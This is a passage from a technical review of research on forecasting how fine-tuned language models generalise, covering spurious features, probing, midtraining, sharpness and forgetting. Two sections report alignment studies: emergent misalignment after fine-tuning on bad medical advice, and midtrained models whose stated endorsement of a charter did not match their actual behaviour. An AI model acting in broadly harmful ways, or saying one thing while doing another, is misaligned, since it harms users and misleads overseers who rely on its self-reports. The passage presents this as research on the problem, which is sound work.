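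Twenty datasets is a small sample, however, and datasets that share a grammatical phenomenon are not independent. Even if all twenty were independent, a correlation of −0.50 would have a 95% interval of roughly −0.77 to −0.07. With the loss-curve measure, the ease of the spurious feature alone predicted the outcome about as well as the ratio did in BERT (−0.62) and RoBERTa (−0.72). The ratio ranks datasets within one model but does not transfer between models. T5 needed more s-only examples than the others, which Lovering and colleagues attribute to how they attached a classifier to it.

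The language datasets had no *t-only* sentences, which have the target feature without the spurious one, because these are often hard to generate. A model that follows the "both hold" rule would therefore still pass the test, as it would on HANS.

### Encoded but unused

BERT and T5 scored above 99% on each of the 20 target features when they had to learn it in isolation, so both models could use all of them. They failed to use a target feature only when an easier feature was also available and the data contained too little evidence against the easier one.

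This resolves the contradiction between the two kinds of research on BERT. Probing experiments show that a classifier can find a feature when nothing competes with it, while HANS measures what a model does when features compete. Lovering and colleagues suggest counting a feature as sufficiently encoded only if it is as easy to extract as surface properties such as which words occur. By that standard, 90% probe accuracy for who did what to whom is weak evidence of sufficient encoding unless we also know how much easier word overlap is to extract.

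Networks without any pre-training behave in a similar way. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers on pictures in which two properties predicted the label equally well. The trained networks represented colour better than shape, and shape better than texture. Colour was also the easiest for a linear probe to decode from the untrained networks, whose weights were random, followed by shape and then texture. The property that a network represented less well sometimes became harder to decode than it had been before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

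They also found that a network can rely more on an easy feature than on one that predicts the label better. In this experiment, the inputs were strings of 32 ones and zeros. A single linear layer could read the easy feature from the first half, while the hard feature in the second half required combining bits non-linearly. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but a five-layer network relied mainly on the easy feature even when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time.

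When neither of two features is perfectly reliable, it is reasonable for a model to make some use of the less reliable one, since the two together can be more accurate than either alone. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) therefore compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data and counted only the excess reliance on the shortcut. When they made a feature easier to extract by enlarging its signal, excess reliance increased. Excess reliance was close to zero in linear models, appeared with a single non-linear hidden layer, and grew with depth. These experiments provide evidence of causation, which Lovering and colleagues say their own correlations do not. However, the networks were small and trained from scratch.

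### The same test under reinforcement learning

Developers also fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates text and learns from a reward instead of a correct answer. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the 2021 design with this method. They gave GPT-2 the openings of film reviews with short prefixes added, and a separate sentiment model scored its continuations. GPT-2 earned a reward for a positive continuation if the prefix contained the target feature, and for a negative one if it didn't.

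| Target feature | Spurious feature | MDL(s)/MDL(t) | s-only share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | Starts with a dash | 0.19 | 50% |
| Rating of at least 6 out of 10 | Contains "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Starts with "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| Starts with a dash | Even number of spaces | 5.64 | none |

The order matches the prediction. The top and bottom rows swap the roles of the same two features, so the outcome changed because of which feature earned the reward. The 50% figure is doubtful, however, because reward on prompts with both features dropped sharply at that share. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt, which would earn full reward on s-only prompts without using either feature.

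Cruz and colleagues also tested t-only prompts, which the 2021 language experiments lacked. More s-only training examples improved the model's reward on t-only prompts in the rating task, but not in most of the other tasks. A model can therefore learn that the spurious feature is insufficient without learning that it is irrelevant, and a forecast based on s-only examples can miss this. They also discarded runs that did poorly on prompts with neither feature, so their results cover only training that went reasonably well.

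### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

If the base model's representations determine what fine-tuning learns, changing them should change the result. Yang and Park tested this on their small transformers trained on cities. When they added each city's true coordinates to the model's activations during both pre-training and fine-tuning, accuracy on the shifted test rose from 0.17 to 0.90. With shuffled coordinates, which give every city a consistent but wrong location, accuracy stayed at 0.17. They also trained two poor base models to imitate the activations of a good one, which raised their accuracy to 0.28 and 0.27. Imitating the good model's outputs instead did not help. Imitating activations also raised the accuracy of Pythia-160M, a small language model, on a two-step reasoning test from 0.256 to 0.403.

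Predicting generalisation from the same representations worked much less well than these interventions. Yang and Park ranked their base models with a linear probe before fine-tuning. The top tenth contained only 7 of the 15 models that went on to generalise well. About one in four models in the top tenth generalised well, compared with one in twenty overall.

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, worked out mathematically how pre-training can make a feature easier to use. Their model is a *diagonal linear network*, which computes a weighted sum of input features where each weight is built from products of two trainable numbers. Among all the weights that fit the fine-tuning data, training selects those with the smallest total penalty, and the penalty on a feature depends on how strongly pre-training used it. With one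 choice of settings (c = 0.01, λ = 0 and γ = 0 in their formula), the penalty for giving a feature a weight of 1 is 0.23 if pre-training also gave it a weight of 1, and 1.81 if pre-training did not use it. But when γ, the size of the output weights at the start of fine-tuning, is large, the penalty is almost the same for every feature, so measuring what pre-training made easy would not help predict which feature the model will rely on.

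*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which a feature that is completely absent when fine-tuning begins stays absent. Fine-tuning instead reduces the loss by distorting features the model already has. Lovering and colleagues had made the weaker suggestion that fine-tuning may not bring out a feature unless it is extractable enough beforehand.

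The most precise forecasts come from Marty and colleagues. Their networks judged whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5, while the digit's colour and a small watermark also carried information about the answer. They measured the cost of each feature by training networks on data in which all the other features were shuffled. They then used these costs to compute the dataset size at which a network should switch from one feature to another. Predicted and observed sizes had a Pearson correlation of 0.976 across their configurations.

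As the training data grew, networks switched from the colour shortcut to the digit's shape. But when the watermarks were more predictive than the shape, large datasets led networks to memorise the watermarks, which does not carry over to new settings. Spurious features can therefore be hard to learn, and when such a feature is very predictive in the training data, more examples from the same source can make generalisation worse. These networks started from random weights and the researchers designed all the features, so the near-perfect correlation is an upper bound on what to expect from a language model and a real dataset.

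Architecture also affects how strongly a model favours easy features. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) compared transformers with plain feed-forward networks on parity features, where the answer depends on whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Larger sets make the feature harder to learn. The feed-forward networks had a weaker bias towards simple features and, given more data, learned very complex ones much better than the transformers did. The gap came from differences in learning speed under a fixed training budget.

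### Choosing the features and the probe

This kind of forecast needs a list of competing features, which a developer may not have, but automatic search can help. *UNMASK* (2026) found ten candidate shortcuts in MNLI, and three versions of word overlap had the largest effects, changing predictions by 11 to 15 percentage points. Six of the ten affected both of the architectures tested, and three others affected only BERT, so a given model may not use every correlation in the dataset. *UNMASK* measured these effects after fine-tuning.

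Even with a complete list, measuring MDL(t) requires examples that separate the target from the spurious feature. A developer who already has many such examples could add them to the training data and might avoid the problem without forecasting it. The measurement is most useful when these examples are expensive and the developer needs to know how many to collect.

The 2021 and 2023 experiments on language models paired one spurious feature with one target, but real datasets usually contain several shortcuts. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured how available different features were in a set of bird photographs. When two shortcuts were present, the measure detected only the one that the network learned first. Measured availability also rose when a feature agreed with the label more often, so the measure did not separate how easy a feature is to learn from how well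 it predicts the label.

The result also depends on how one measures ease. Voita and Titov found that description length gave stable results across ten probe settings, while accuracy did not. Voita (2020), in *mdl probes*, reports that changing the random seed was enough to change which of two ELMo layers had the higher accuracy. But description length can also fail. In the synthetic experiments of Lovering and colleagues, two of the targets took more than 200,000 bits for 200,000 yes-or-no labels, which is worse than sending the labels without a model. The classifiers had overfitted the small early blocks and made confident mistakes on the next ones. In Lovering and colleagues' table above, switching from description length to the loss curve weakened BERT's correlation from −0.82 to −0.64 but strengthened T5's from −0.67 to −0.81, so neither measure is clearly better.

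A long code can also result either from drawing out an ability that the base model already has or from teaching it a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that description length does not cleanly distinguish the two. A few examples may be enough to draw out an existing ability, so the two cases call for different remedies.

The language models in the 2021 and 2023 tests are tiny by current standards, and each input had a feature that was either present or absent. Fine-tuning for open-ended answers fits this scheme less easily, because the spurious feature may be in the response. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) describes training data in which 90% of the correct answers include an irrelevant date, so a model might learn to add dates to everything. The unwanted property can also appear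 well outside the training task. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training on financial advice from a right-leaning set of Reddit posts moved a model's answers to the right on unrelated political topics. Its method more than halved this drift without anyone naming the property in advance, but it acts during fine-tuning and does not predict the drift. To use the ratio here, a developer would have to suspect political slant before training and build examples that separate it from good financial advice.

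## Preferences acquired in pre-training

Pre-training largely determines how easily a classifier can extract a feature, so a base model favours some rules over others before fine-tuning begins. A developer can measure this preference directly by fine-tuning the base model on an artificial task that two rules fit equally well, then seeing which rule it adopts. This takes only a small training run before the real one.

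### The ambiguous-data test

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built 20 tasks of this kind. Each pairs one of four linguistic features, such as whether the main verb is in the "-ing" form, with one of five surface features, such as whether the sentence contains "the". These simplified sentences illustrate one of the tasks.

| Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" form? | Contains "the"? | Use |
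|---|---|---|---|
| Some men were hoping that she sold the vase. | yes | yes | training, label 1 |
| Some men hoped that she was selling a vase. | no | no | training, label 0 |
| Some men were hoping that she sold a vase. | yes | no | test, label 1 |
| Some men hoped that she was selling the vase. | no | yes | test, label 0 |

Both features predict the training labels perfectly, but they predict opposite labels on the test sentences. The second verb always has the opposite form to the main verb, so a model cannot identify the main verb's form by detecting "-ing" anywhere in the sentence.

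The *linguistic bias score* is the Matthews correlation (a correlation between two yes-or-no variables) between the model's answers and the linguistic labels. It is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic rule and −1 if it always follows the surface rule. When the model is equally accurate on examples with either linguistic label, the score is 2 × accuracy − 1, so 75% accuracy gives 0.5.

Unlike HANS, the test also detects models that follow the "both hold" rule, because they would answer 0 to every test sentence and get a linguistic bias score of 0.

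Warstadt and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on every feature in isolation. They discarded results involving features that the model failed to learn, because a preference between two features means little if the model cannot use one of them.

### Representing a feature long before preferring it

Warstadt and colleagues pre-trained 12 versions of RoBERTa, each on 1 million to 1 billion words. They also tested the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pre-trained on about 30 billion words. They fine-tuned each model on purely ambiguous data, and again after replacing 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the data with sentences that support the linguistic rule and contradict the surface rule.

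| Words of pre-training | Preference after purely ambiguous data | Disambiguating data needed for the linguistic rule to start winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | surface | more than 1% for a complete switch |
| 10 million | surface | 0.3% to 1% |
| 100 million | surface | 0.3% to 1% |
| 1 billion | surface | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | often linguistic, but still often surface | switch already under way at 0% |

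A consistent preference for linguistic features appeared only somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words of pre-training, but the models could represent most of the features much earlier. Even models pre-trained on a million words learned to classify sentences by the form of the main verb when no other feature predicted the label.

Warstadt and colleagues conclude that a model learns to extract features early in pre-training and learns which of them matter only much later. A possible explanation is that further pre-training could make linguistic features easier to extract relative to surface ones, without changing the scores on the isolated features. The study did not measure extractability, so this is only an interpretation. RoBERTa-base is also a single model, and it was trained on additional kinds of text, such as news and web pages, so the quantity of text may not explain the whole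 difference.

The averages combine very different results for different pairs of features. Most models preferred the linguistic rule to one based on sentence length, even without disambiguating data, but strongly preferred a rule based on capitalisation to the linguistic rule. When the choice was between irregular past-tense verbs and capitalisation, RoBERTa-base needed 10 disambiguating sentences out of 10,000 to adopt the linguistic rule. The models pre-trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100, and those pre-trained on 1 million words never adopted it.

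### Reading preferences from a prompt

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test without any training. They used *in-context learning*, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. Each prompt contained 16 examples, labelled "0" or "1" so that the label names gave no hints, and two features explained the labels equally well. They then tested the model on 1,200 examples where the two features disagreed.

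They compared the original GPT-3 with a version that was also fine-tuned to follow instructions (instruction tuning). For MNLI, the table shows the share of answers that followed a competing feature instead of entailment. A model with no preference would score 50%.

| Competing feature | Original GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Genre (government or fiction) | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| Genre (government or telephone) | 89.1% | 39.5% |
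| Word overlap | 69.5% | 39.2% |
| Length of hypothesis | 52.3% | 27.3% |
| Negation in hypothesis | 41.9% | 34.7% |

The original model tended to use word overlap, the same shortcut that BERT learns when fine-tuned on MNLI, while the instruction-tuned model tended to use entailment. Si and colleagues suggest this may be because instruction tuning included similar tasks, but the two models also differed in pre-training data. On film and restaurant reviews, both models strongly preferred sentiment to features such as length. Neither had a clear preference on toxic comments.

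Contrary examples in the prompt did not always change these preferences. When half of the examples showed that word overlap was the right rule, reliance on overlap rose by 12.7 percentage points in the instruction-tuned model but fell by 0.6 points in the original model. RoBERTa-base had sometimes switched rules after fine-tuning with only ten contrary examples. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but prompting may show which feature a model prefers and not how much training data would change that preference.

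Preferences measured in one model may not apply to another. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) tested models from the GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 families on tasks that depend on syntax and found large differences between the models.

### Comparing in-context learning with fine-tuning

Using prompts to forecast the result of fine-tuning assumes that in-context learning and fine-tuning favour the same rules. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where they do not. The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Flash one-sentence descriptions of invented celebrities, either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description. In the test, they gave the model the description and asked it to choose the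 right name from four.

The model answered almost perfectly when the data was in its prompt. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it always chose names that had come after a description in the training data. A forecast based on the prompted model's accuracy would have been completely wrong. However, when Lampinen and colleagues had the model draw inferences in context and added these to the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model did about as well as the prompted one.

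In-context learning had a smaller advantage over ordinary fine-tuning on data where the reversed facts belonged to a larger network of related facts. On that data, fine-tuning did better than chance. Both methods did poorly when the training data contained only one fact about a category.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compared fine-tuning with in-context learning in 18 models with up to 13 billion parameters. The models learned artificial languages, whose strings follow an explicit grammar. For each model, Ghosh and colleagues correlated the losses on the same test strings under the two methods. The correlations were positive but below 0.8, and they tended to fall as the number of examples grew. Some of the agreement may come from strings that are hard for any learner. In-context learning was also more sensitive than fine-tuning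 to which tokens the language used, even when the grammar stayed the same.

Ghosh and colleagues then tested the models on languages with between one and five changed grammar rules. The two methods did about equally well, and both did well only on the language closest to the original. On MNLI, however, fine-tuning generalised better out of distribution. In-context learning had done better on reversed facts, so the difference between the methods depends on the task, and no fixed correction would turn in-context results into a reliable forecast of fine-tuning results. Neither study tested which of two competing features a model prefers under each method, so they don't show whether the preferences that Si and colleagues measured would survive fine-tuning.

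### Instilling a structural bias on purpose

Researchers have also tried to create helpful preferences deliberately. In *Injecting structural hints*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023) trained GPT-2-sized models first on a *formal language*, a set of strings generated by explicit rules, and then on English, Japanese or Basque. The initial training gave the models a structural bias.

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which formal languages would help a model learn English. They hypothesised that a helpful language has nested structure, as human language does, and that transformers can learn it in a way that generalises to longer strings. Of the four languages they tested, the most helpful consisted of matched brackets in which different types may cross, as in "([{])}". Training on a language of repeated strings, such as "123123", did not reduce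 the loss on English, and training on random strings increased it.

A 1-billion-parameter model trained on about 30 million tokens of the bracket language before English needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the loss that a model trained only on English reached after 1.63 billion, or 33% fewer. In smaller models, training first on any of the four formal languages improved overall accuracy at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but accuracy fell on some types of sentence. These results are for base models and do not show how the models would generalise after fine-tuning.

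Lindemann, Koller and Titov (2024), in *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations*, tested fine-tuned models under distribution shift. They automatically parsed 2.1 million English sentences and generated two random transformations for each. A transformation assigns operations such as swapping or bracketing to grammatical relations such as "object of the verb". They then further trained T5 to produce the transformed sentence from the original sentence and a description of the transformation, without giving it the parse tree.

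They then fine-tuned the model to translate sentences into logical formulas. The first five rows of the table are from SLOG, a benchmark whose test sentences have structures missing from its training data. The last two are from ATIS, a set of questions about flights.

| Test | Ordinary T5 | T5 with transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases in new positions | 79.5% | 87.5% |
| Deeper nesting | 71.1% | 79.8% |
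| Questions in new contexts | 82.4% | 84.8% |
| Questions about new parts of a sentence | 81.4% | 47.6% |
| SLOG overall | 77.6% | 79.3% |
| ATIS, formulas longer than in training | 32.0% | 38.4% |
| ATIS, in-distribution | 85.5% | 84.2% |

The overall gain on SLOG is 1.7 points, about the size of the variation between seeds, but it combines improvements of 8 or 9 points on two kinds of shift with a loss of 34 on another. The loss came from questions about indirect objects and similar cases, when the training data contained questions only about subjects and direct objects. Training on parse trees instead of transformations raised accuracy on those questions to 86.8%, so more syntactic training does not always cause this failure. On ATIS, in-distribution accuracy fell slightly while accuracy on longer formulas rose, so the in-distribution score would not have shown the benefit.

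### Instilling a motive through documents

*Midtraining* is further training between pre-training and fine-tuning. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, used it in a version of the ambiguous-data test on models of up to 110 billion parameters. The models assigned crews to voyages in an invented shipping business. The researchers first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned all the models on the same 8,192 examples, in which both policies lead to the same choice of crew.

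The table shows how often the largest model followed the policy from its documents when the two policies disagreed. In the last column, 164 of the fine-tuning examples supported the opposite policy.

| Policy in the documents | Ambiguous fine-tuning | With 2% conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Minimise cost | 92% | 46% |

The documents determined how the model generalised from ambiguous examples, but a few conflicting examples largely removed this effect. In conversation, the two models trained on charter documents still described and endorsed the charter at about the same rate, so asking them about their motives would not have revealed the difference in their behaviour.

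The documents were less effective for rules that fine-tuning did not demonstrate. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of five charter rules and tested them on two others that appeared only in the documents. Midtraining on the charter documents instead of unrelated text raised compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. They ran most settings with only one seed.

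OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a similar limit. OpenAI trained one model on stories in which AI systems behave well and another on stories in which they behave badly, then gave both the same training in reasoning. The models differed in the expected direction on multiple-choice questions that resembled the stories. On realistic tests of conversation, neither model behaved consistently better. On tests where the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly from each other or from those of a model trained without stories.

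### Using a measured preference to make a forecast

These preferences are most useful for prediction when the training data are completely ambiguous. There, knowing which documents Baines and colleagues had used was enough to predict about nine in ten of the model's choices. With a real dataset, a developer would also need to know the share of examples that separate the competing rules, as with extractability, and would have to measure the preference for the specific features in that dataset.

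A model that generally prefers linguistic rules can still use surface rules on a particular task. Warstadt and colleagues point out that models like RoBERTa-base prefer linguistic rules in the artificial tasks but still use surface rules in natural language inference. They suggest that entailment requires a combination of syntax, meaning and knowledge of the world, which models may need more pre-training to learn and prefer.

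Some benefits of pre-training depend less on the particular training data. *What do Large Language Models Learn beyond Language?* (Madasu and Srivastava, 2022) found that pre-training helped models learn tasks such as recognising palindromes and finding medians. Shuffling the words in the pre-training text reduced BERT's performance by only about 2%. The test examples came from the same source as the training examples, so the study shows that pre-training makes new tasks easier to learn, but not whether it makes generalisation under shift more predictable. Midtraining may need a closer match between its data and the fine-tuning data, since *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) reports that it can improve in-domain results when the two are similar.

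The fine-tuning method can also change the preference. *ROSE* (2022) repeated two of the tasks from Warstadt and colleagues with a method that updates only some of a model's weights. These models preferred the linguistic features more strongly than models fine-tuned in the ordinary way, so a preference measured with one training method may not hold for another.

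## Biases that come from the fine-tuning method

The fine-tuning method adds its own inductive bias to that of the base model. Researchers have proposed that a fine-tuned model generalises better if training preserves pre-trained features, ends in a flat region of the loss surface, finds a simple solution or stays close to the base model. Developers can influence some of these properties through the choices they make before training, but can measure others only after training.

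### Preserving pre-trained features

A classifier built on a pre-trained model has a feature extractor, which turns an input into activations, and a final layer called the *head*, which turns those activations into an answer. The head usually starts with random weights. Full fine-tuning trains both parts, while *linear probing* trains only the head. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed that full fine-tuning can do worse than linear probing under a large distribution shift, and traced this to the head's random starting weights.

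They analysed a linear model, f(x) = vᵀBx, where B is the feature extractor and v is the head.

1. A random head gives wrong answers at first, so training changes both v and B.
2. The gradient changes B only along directions that occur in the training inputs. Features in all perpendicular directions stay as they were.
3. The head adapts to the changed features and then gives wrong answers on inputs whose features did not change.

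This is called *feature distortion*. In an invented example, the right answer is x₁ + x₂ and the pre-trained extractor already computes this sum, so the ideal head is 1. Every training example has x₂ = 0. The table shows where gradient descent with very small steps ends up.

| Initial head | Final head | Final extractor | Answer for (1, 0) | Answer for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 0.79 |
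| 1 | 1 | x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 1.82 |

All three models fit the training data perfectly, but only the one with a good initial head predicts correctly on (0, 1). Linear probing would reach a head of 1 from any starting point because it keeps the feature extractor fixed.

Kumar and colleagues therefore proposed a two-stage method that first trains the head alone and then fine-tunes the whole model. They compared the methods on ten distribution shifts, all in image classification.

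| Method | Average in-distribution accuracy | Average accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Two-stage | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were two test sets designed to replicate the original data closely. Full fine-tuning could also do better when the pre-trained features were poorer. Even when the researchers used the shifted test data to choose the learning rate and early stopping point, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and linear probing 67.1%.

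A developer knows before training whether the head will be randomly initialised, and linear probing takes little compute. But the theory predicts only which method should do better when the features are good and the shift is large, not how accurate either will be. The developer still has to judge whether those two conditions hold.

BERT starts fine-tuning on MNLI with a randomly initialised head, so feature distortion may contribute to its failures on HANS and to the variation between seeds. A language model that answers in words instead keeps the output layer it learned in pre-training. Kumar and colleagues proved that fine-tuning from a linear-probed head causes no error under shift when the features are perfect, which suggests that reusing a suitable output layer should reduce distortion. However, a pre-trained output layer may not suit the new task, and their experiments did not include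 language models.

### Flat minima

Another proposal concerns *sharpness*, which is how much the loss rises when the weights are slightly perturbed. The intuition is that a distribution shift moves the loss surface a little, so a model in a wide, flat valley should still have a low loss. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, mainly used this version:

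S(w) = max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ρ|wᵢ| for every weight i

Here L is the training loss, w the trained weights, δ the perturbation and ρ a small number such as 0.0005. They averaged S over small batches of training examples.

The limit on each perturbation is proportional to the weight because a network can often compute the same function with different weights. For example, f(x) = uvx equals x both when u = 1 and v = 1 and when u = 10 and v = 0.1. Adding 0.1 to v gives 1.1x with the first setting and 2x with the second, so a perturbation of fixed size would make the second look much sharper. Raising v by 10% gives 1.1x in both cases.

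Andriushchenko and colleagues computed sharpness for 50 of the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned on MNLI. If flat minima generalise better, sharpness should correlate positively with error on HANS. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.04, although error on one part of HANS ranged from 45% to 95% across the models. The correlation was sometimes weakly negative, meaning that sharper models did slightly better. The models differ only in their seed, so differences in data or settings cannot have masked a relationship between sharpness and error.

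The relationship was reversed in 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and text, all but one fine-tuned on ImageNet photographs. The flatter models consistently made more errors on three shifted test sets. Andriushchenko and colleagues point to the learning rate. Higher rates tended to produce flatter minima but also moved the features further from those of the original CLIP, which had learned from a much larger and more varied dataset. Preserving those features seems to have mattered more here than flatness.

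They also used a diagonal linear network, the kind of model that Anguita and colleagues analysed, to show why no single definition of sharpness is likely to work everywhere. If the network gives feature i a weight of βᵢ and the perturbations are scaled suitably, average sharpness equals the sum of all |βᵢ|, which is a good guide when only a few features matter. Worst-case sharpness equals the largest |βᵢ|, which is more suitable when many features matter. Choosing the right measure therefore requires knowing something about the true rule.

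Measuring sharpness also requires the trained weights, so it could not forecast generalisation before training even if the correlation had been strong. The learning rate is known before training and was more informative in the CLIP experiments.

### Simple and stable solutions

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could fit the data by learning to give bad medical advice or by learning to be harmful in general. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found that a model can learn the narrow solution if training also penalises changes in its behaviour elsewhere. The broad solution reached a lower loss and was more robust to perturbations, which may be why ordinary fine-tuning finds it. Zhang and colleagues tried to find a better-aligned solution by changing the learning schedule but failed, which is consistent with this explanation.

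Stability may help predict which solution a model will learn, but here the more stable solution is the unwanted one. Soligo and colleagues also compared solutions they had already trained, so their measurements explain emergent misalignment after the fact. Emergent misalignment may also depend on superficial properties of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few harmless examples seemed to reverse it almost immediately, but this was largely due to a difference in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned again.

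The *local learning coefficient*, written λ, is a more formal measure of simplicity. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, define it through V(ε), the volume of weight settings around a solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum there:

λ = −lim log₂[V(ε/2) / V(ε)] as ε goes to 0

A low λ means that many changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged. Three simple loss functions of two weights, a and b, illustrate this.

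| Loss | V(ε/2) / V(ε) | λ |
|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 0.50 | 1 |
| a² (b has no effect) | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| a⁴ (b has no effect) | 0.84 | 0.25 |

In Bayesian statistics, the log of the odds in favour of solution A over solution B after n training examples is approximately

n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) ln n

where L is the average loss per example. If the losses are equal and A's coefficient is lower by 1, then with 10,000 examples the odds favour A by about 10,000 to 1. An extra loss of only 0.001 per example for A would cancel this advantage, so λ decides the matter only when the losses are almost identical. Ordinary training is not Bayesian inference, and Wang and Murfet describe the link between them as a hypothesis with some support.

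They tested it on transformers that classify sequences of parentheses. The training data fit two rules equally well. Equal-Count accepts any sequence with as many opening as closing parentheses, while Nested accepts only sequences that are properly nested. The training data left out sequences on which the rules disagree, such as "))((", but the shifted test included them. The researchers estimated how much each training example raised or lowered λ for models that had already learned one rule or the other. They then added more examples of the most influential types and trained 100 new models on each dataset.

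| Training data | Mean accuracy on the shifted test, if Nested is the correct rule |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With more "almost nested" sequences | 0.004 |
| With more "almost equal" sequences | 0.497 |

Both rules reject all the added sequences, so none of the new examples contradicts either rule. Lovering and colleagues used the share of s-only examples as their measure of evidence. That share was zero in all three datasets, so it could not have predicted the change. Examples that look irrelevant to the choice between two rules can still affect which one a model learns.

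The final effect was in the predicted direction, but the proposed mechanism was only partly right. The "almost nested" sequences raised λ for Nested and left it about the same for Equal-Count, as intended. The "almost equal" sequences were supposed to raise λ for Equal-Count, but they lowered it for all models, and most for those that had learned Nested.

These experiments are also very small. The parentheses models had three layers and started from random weights, and the language model in a separate experiment had 3 million parameters. Measuring λ for both rules required models that had already learned each one, so the method can forecast the next run only after many earlier runs on the same task. A developer with a large base model and no list of the solutions it might learn cannot yet use it.

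### Staying close to the base model

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to reproduce given answers, whereas reinforcement learning is usually *on-policy*, meaning that the model learns from answers it generates during training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that on-policy training tends to find solutions close to the base model and therefore causes less *forgetting*, a side effect in which the model loses abilities it had before.

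They measure the distance between the two models with the *KL divergence*,

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) ln[π₀(y)/π(y)]

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the base model and the fine-tuned model give to answer y, averaged over prompts from the new task. Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. Both fine-tuned models below are right 99% of the time.

| Model | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) | KL from base |
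|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Rewarded for any right answer | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| Trained to copy answer B | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 3.25 |

When a question has two correct answers, rewarding correctness can leave their relative odds unchanged, while training the model to copy someone else's answers can shift those odds without improving accuracy. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards and under certain conditions on the models available, reinforcement learning converges to the fully correct solution closest to the starting model.

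In experiments that fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use with dozens of settings, reinforcement learning left scores on older benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them as it improved the new task. In a small image-recognition experiment, a curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variance in forgetting. The best measure of weight change explained 58%, and the best measure of activation change explained 55%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variance.

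The method alone did not determine how much a model forgot. In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which correct labels were closest to the base model's outputs, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on outputs from a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's results.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reports the same difference in forgetting. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points. The supervised version learned from a larger Llama model's answers, and the losses are averages over tasks other than the target.

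| Target task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic game | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

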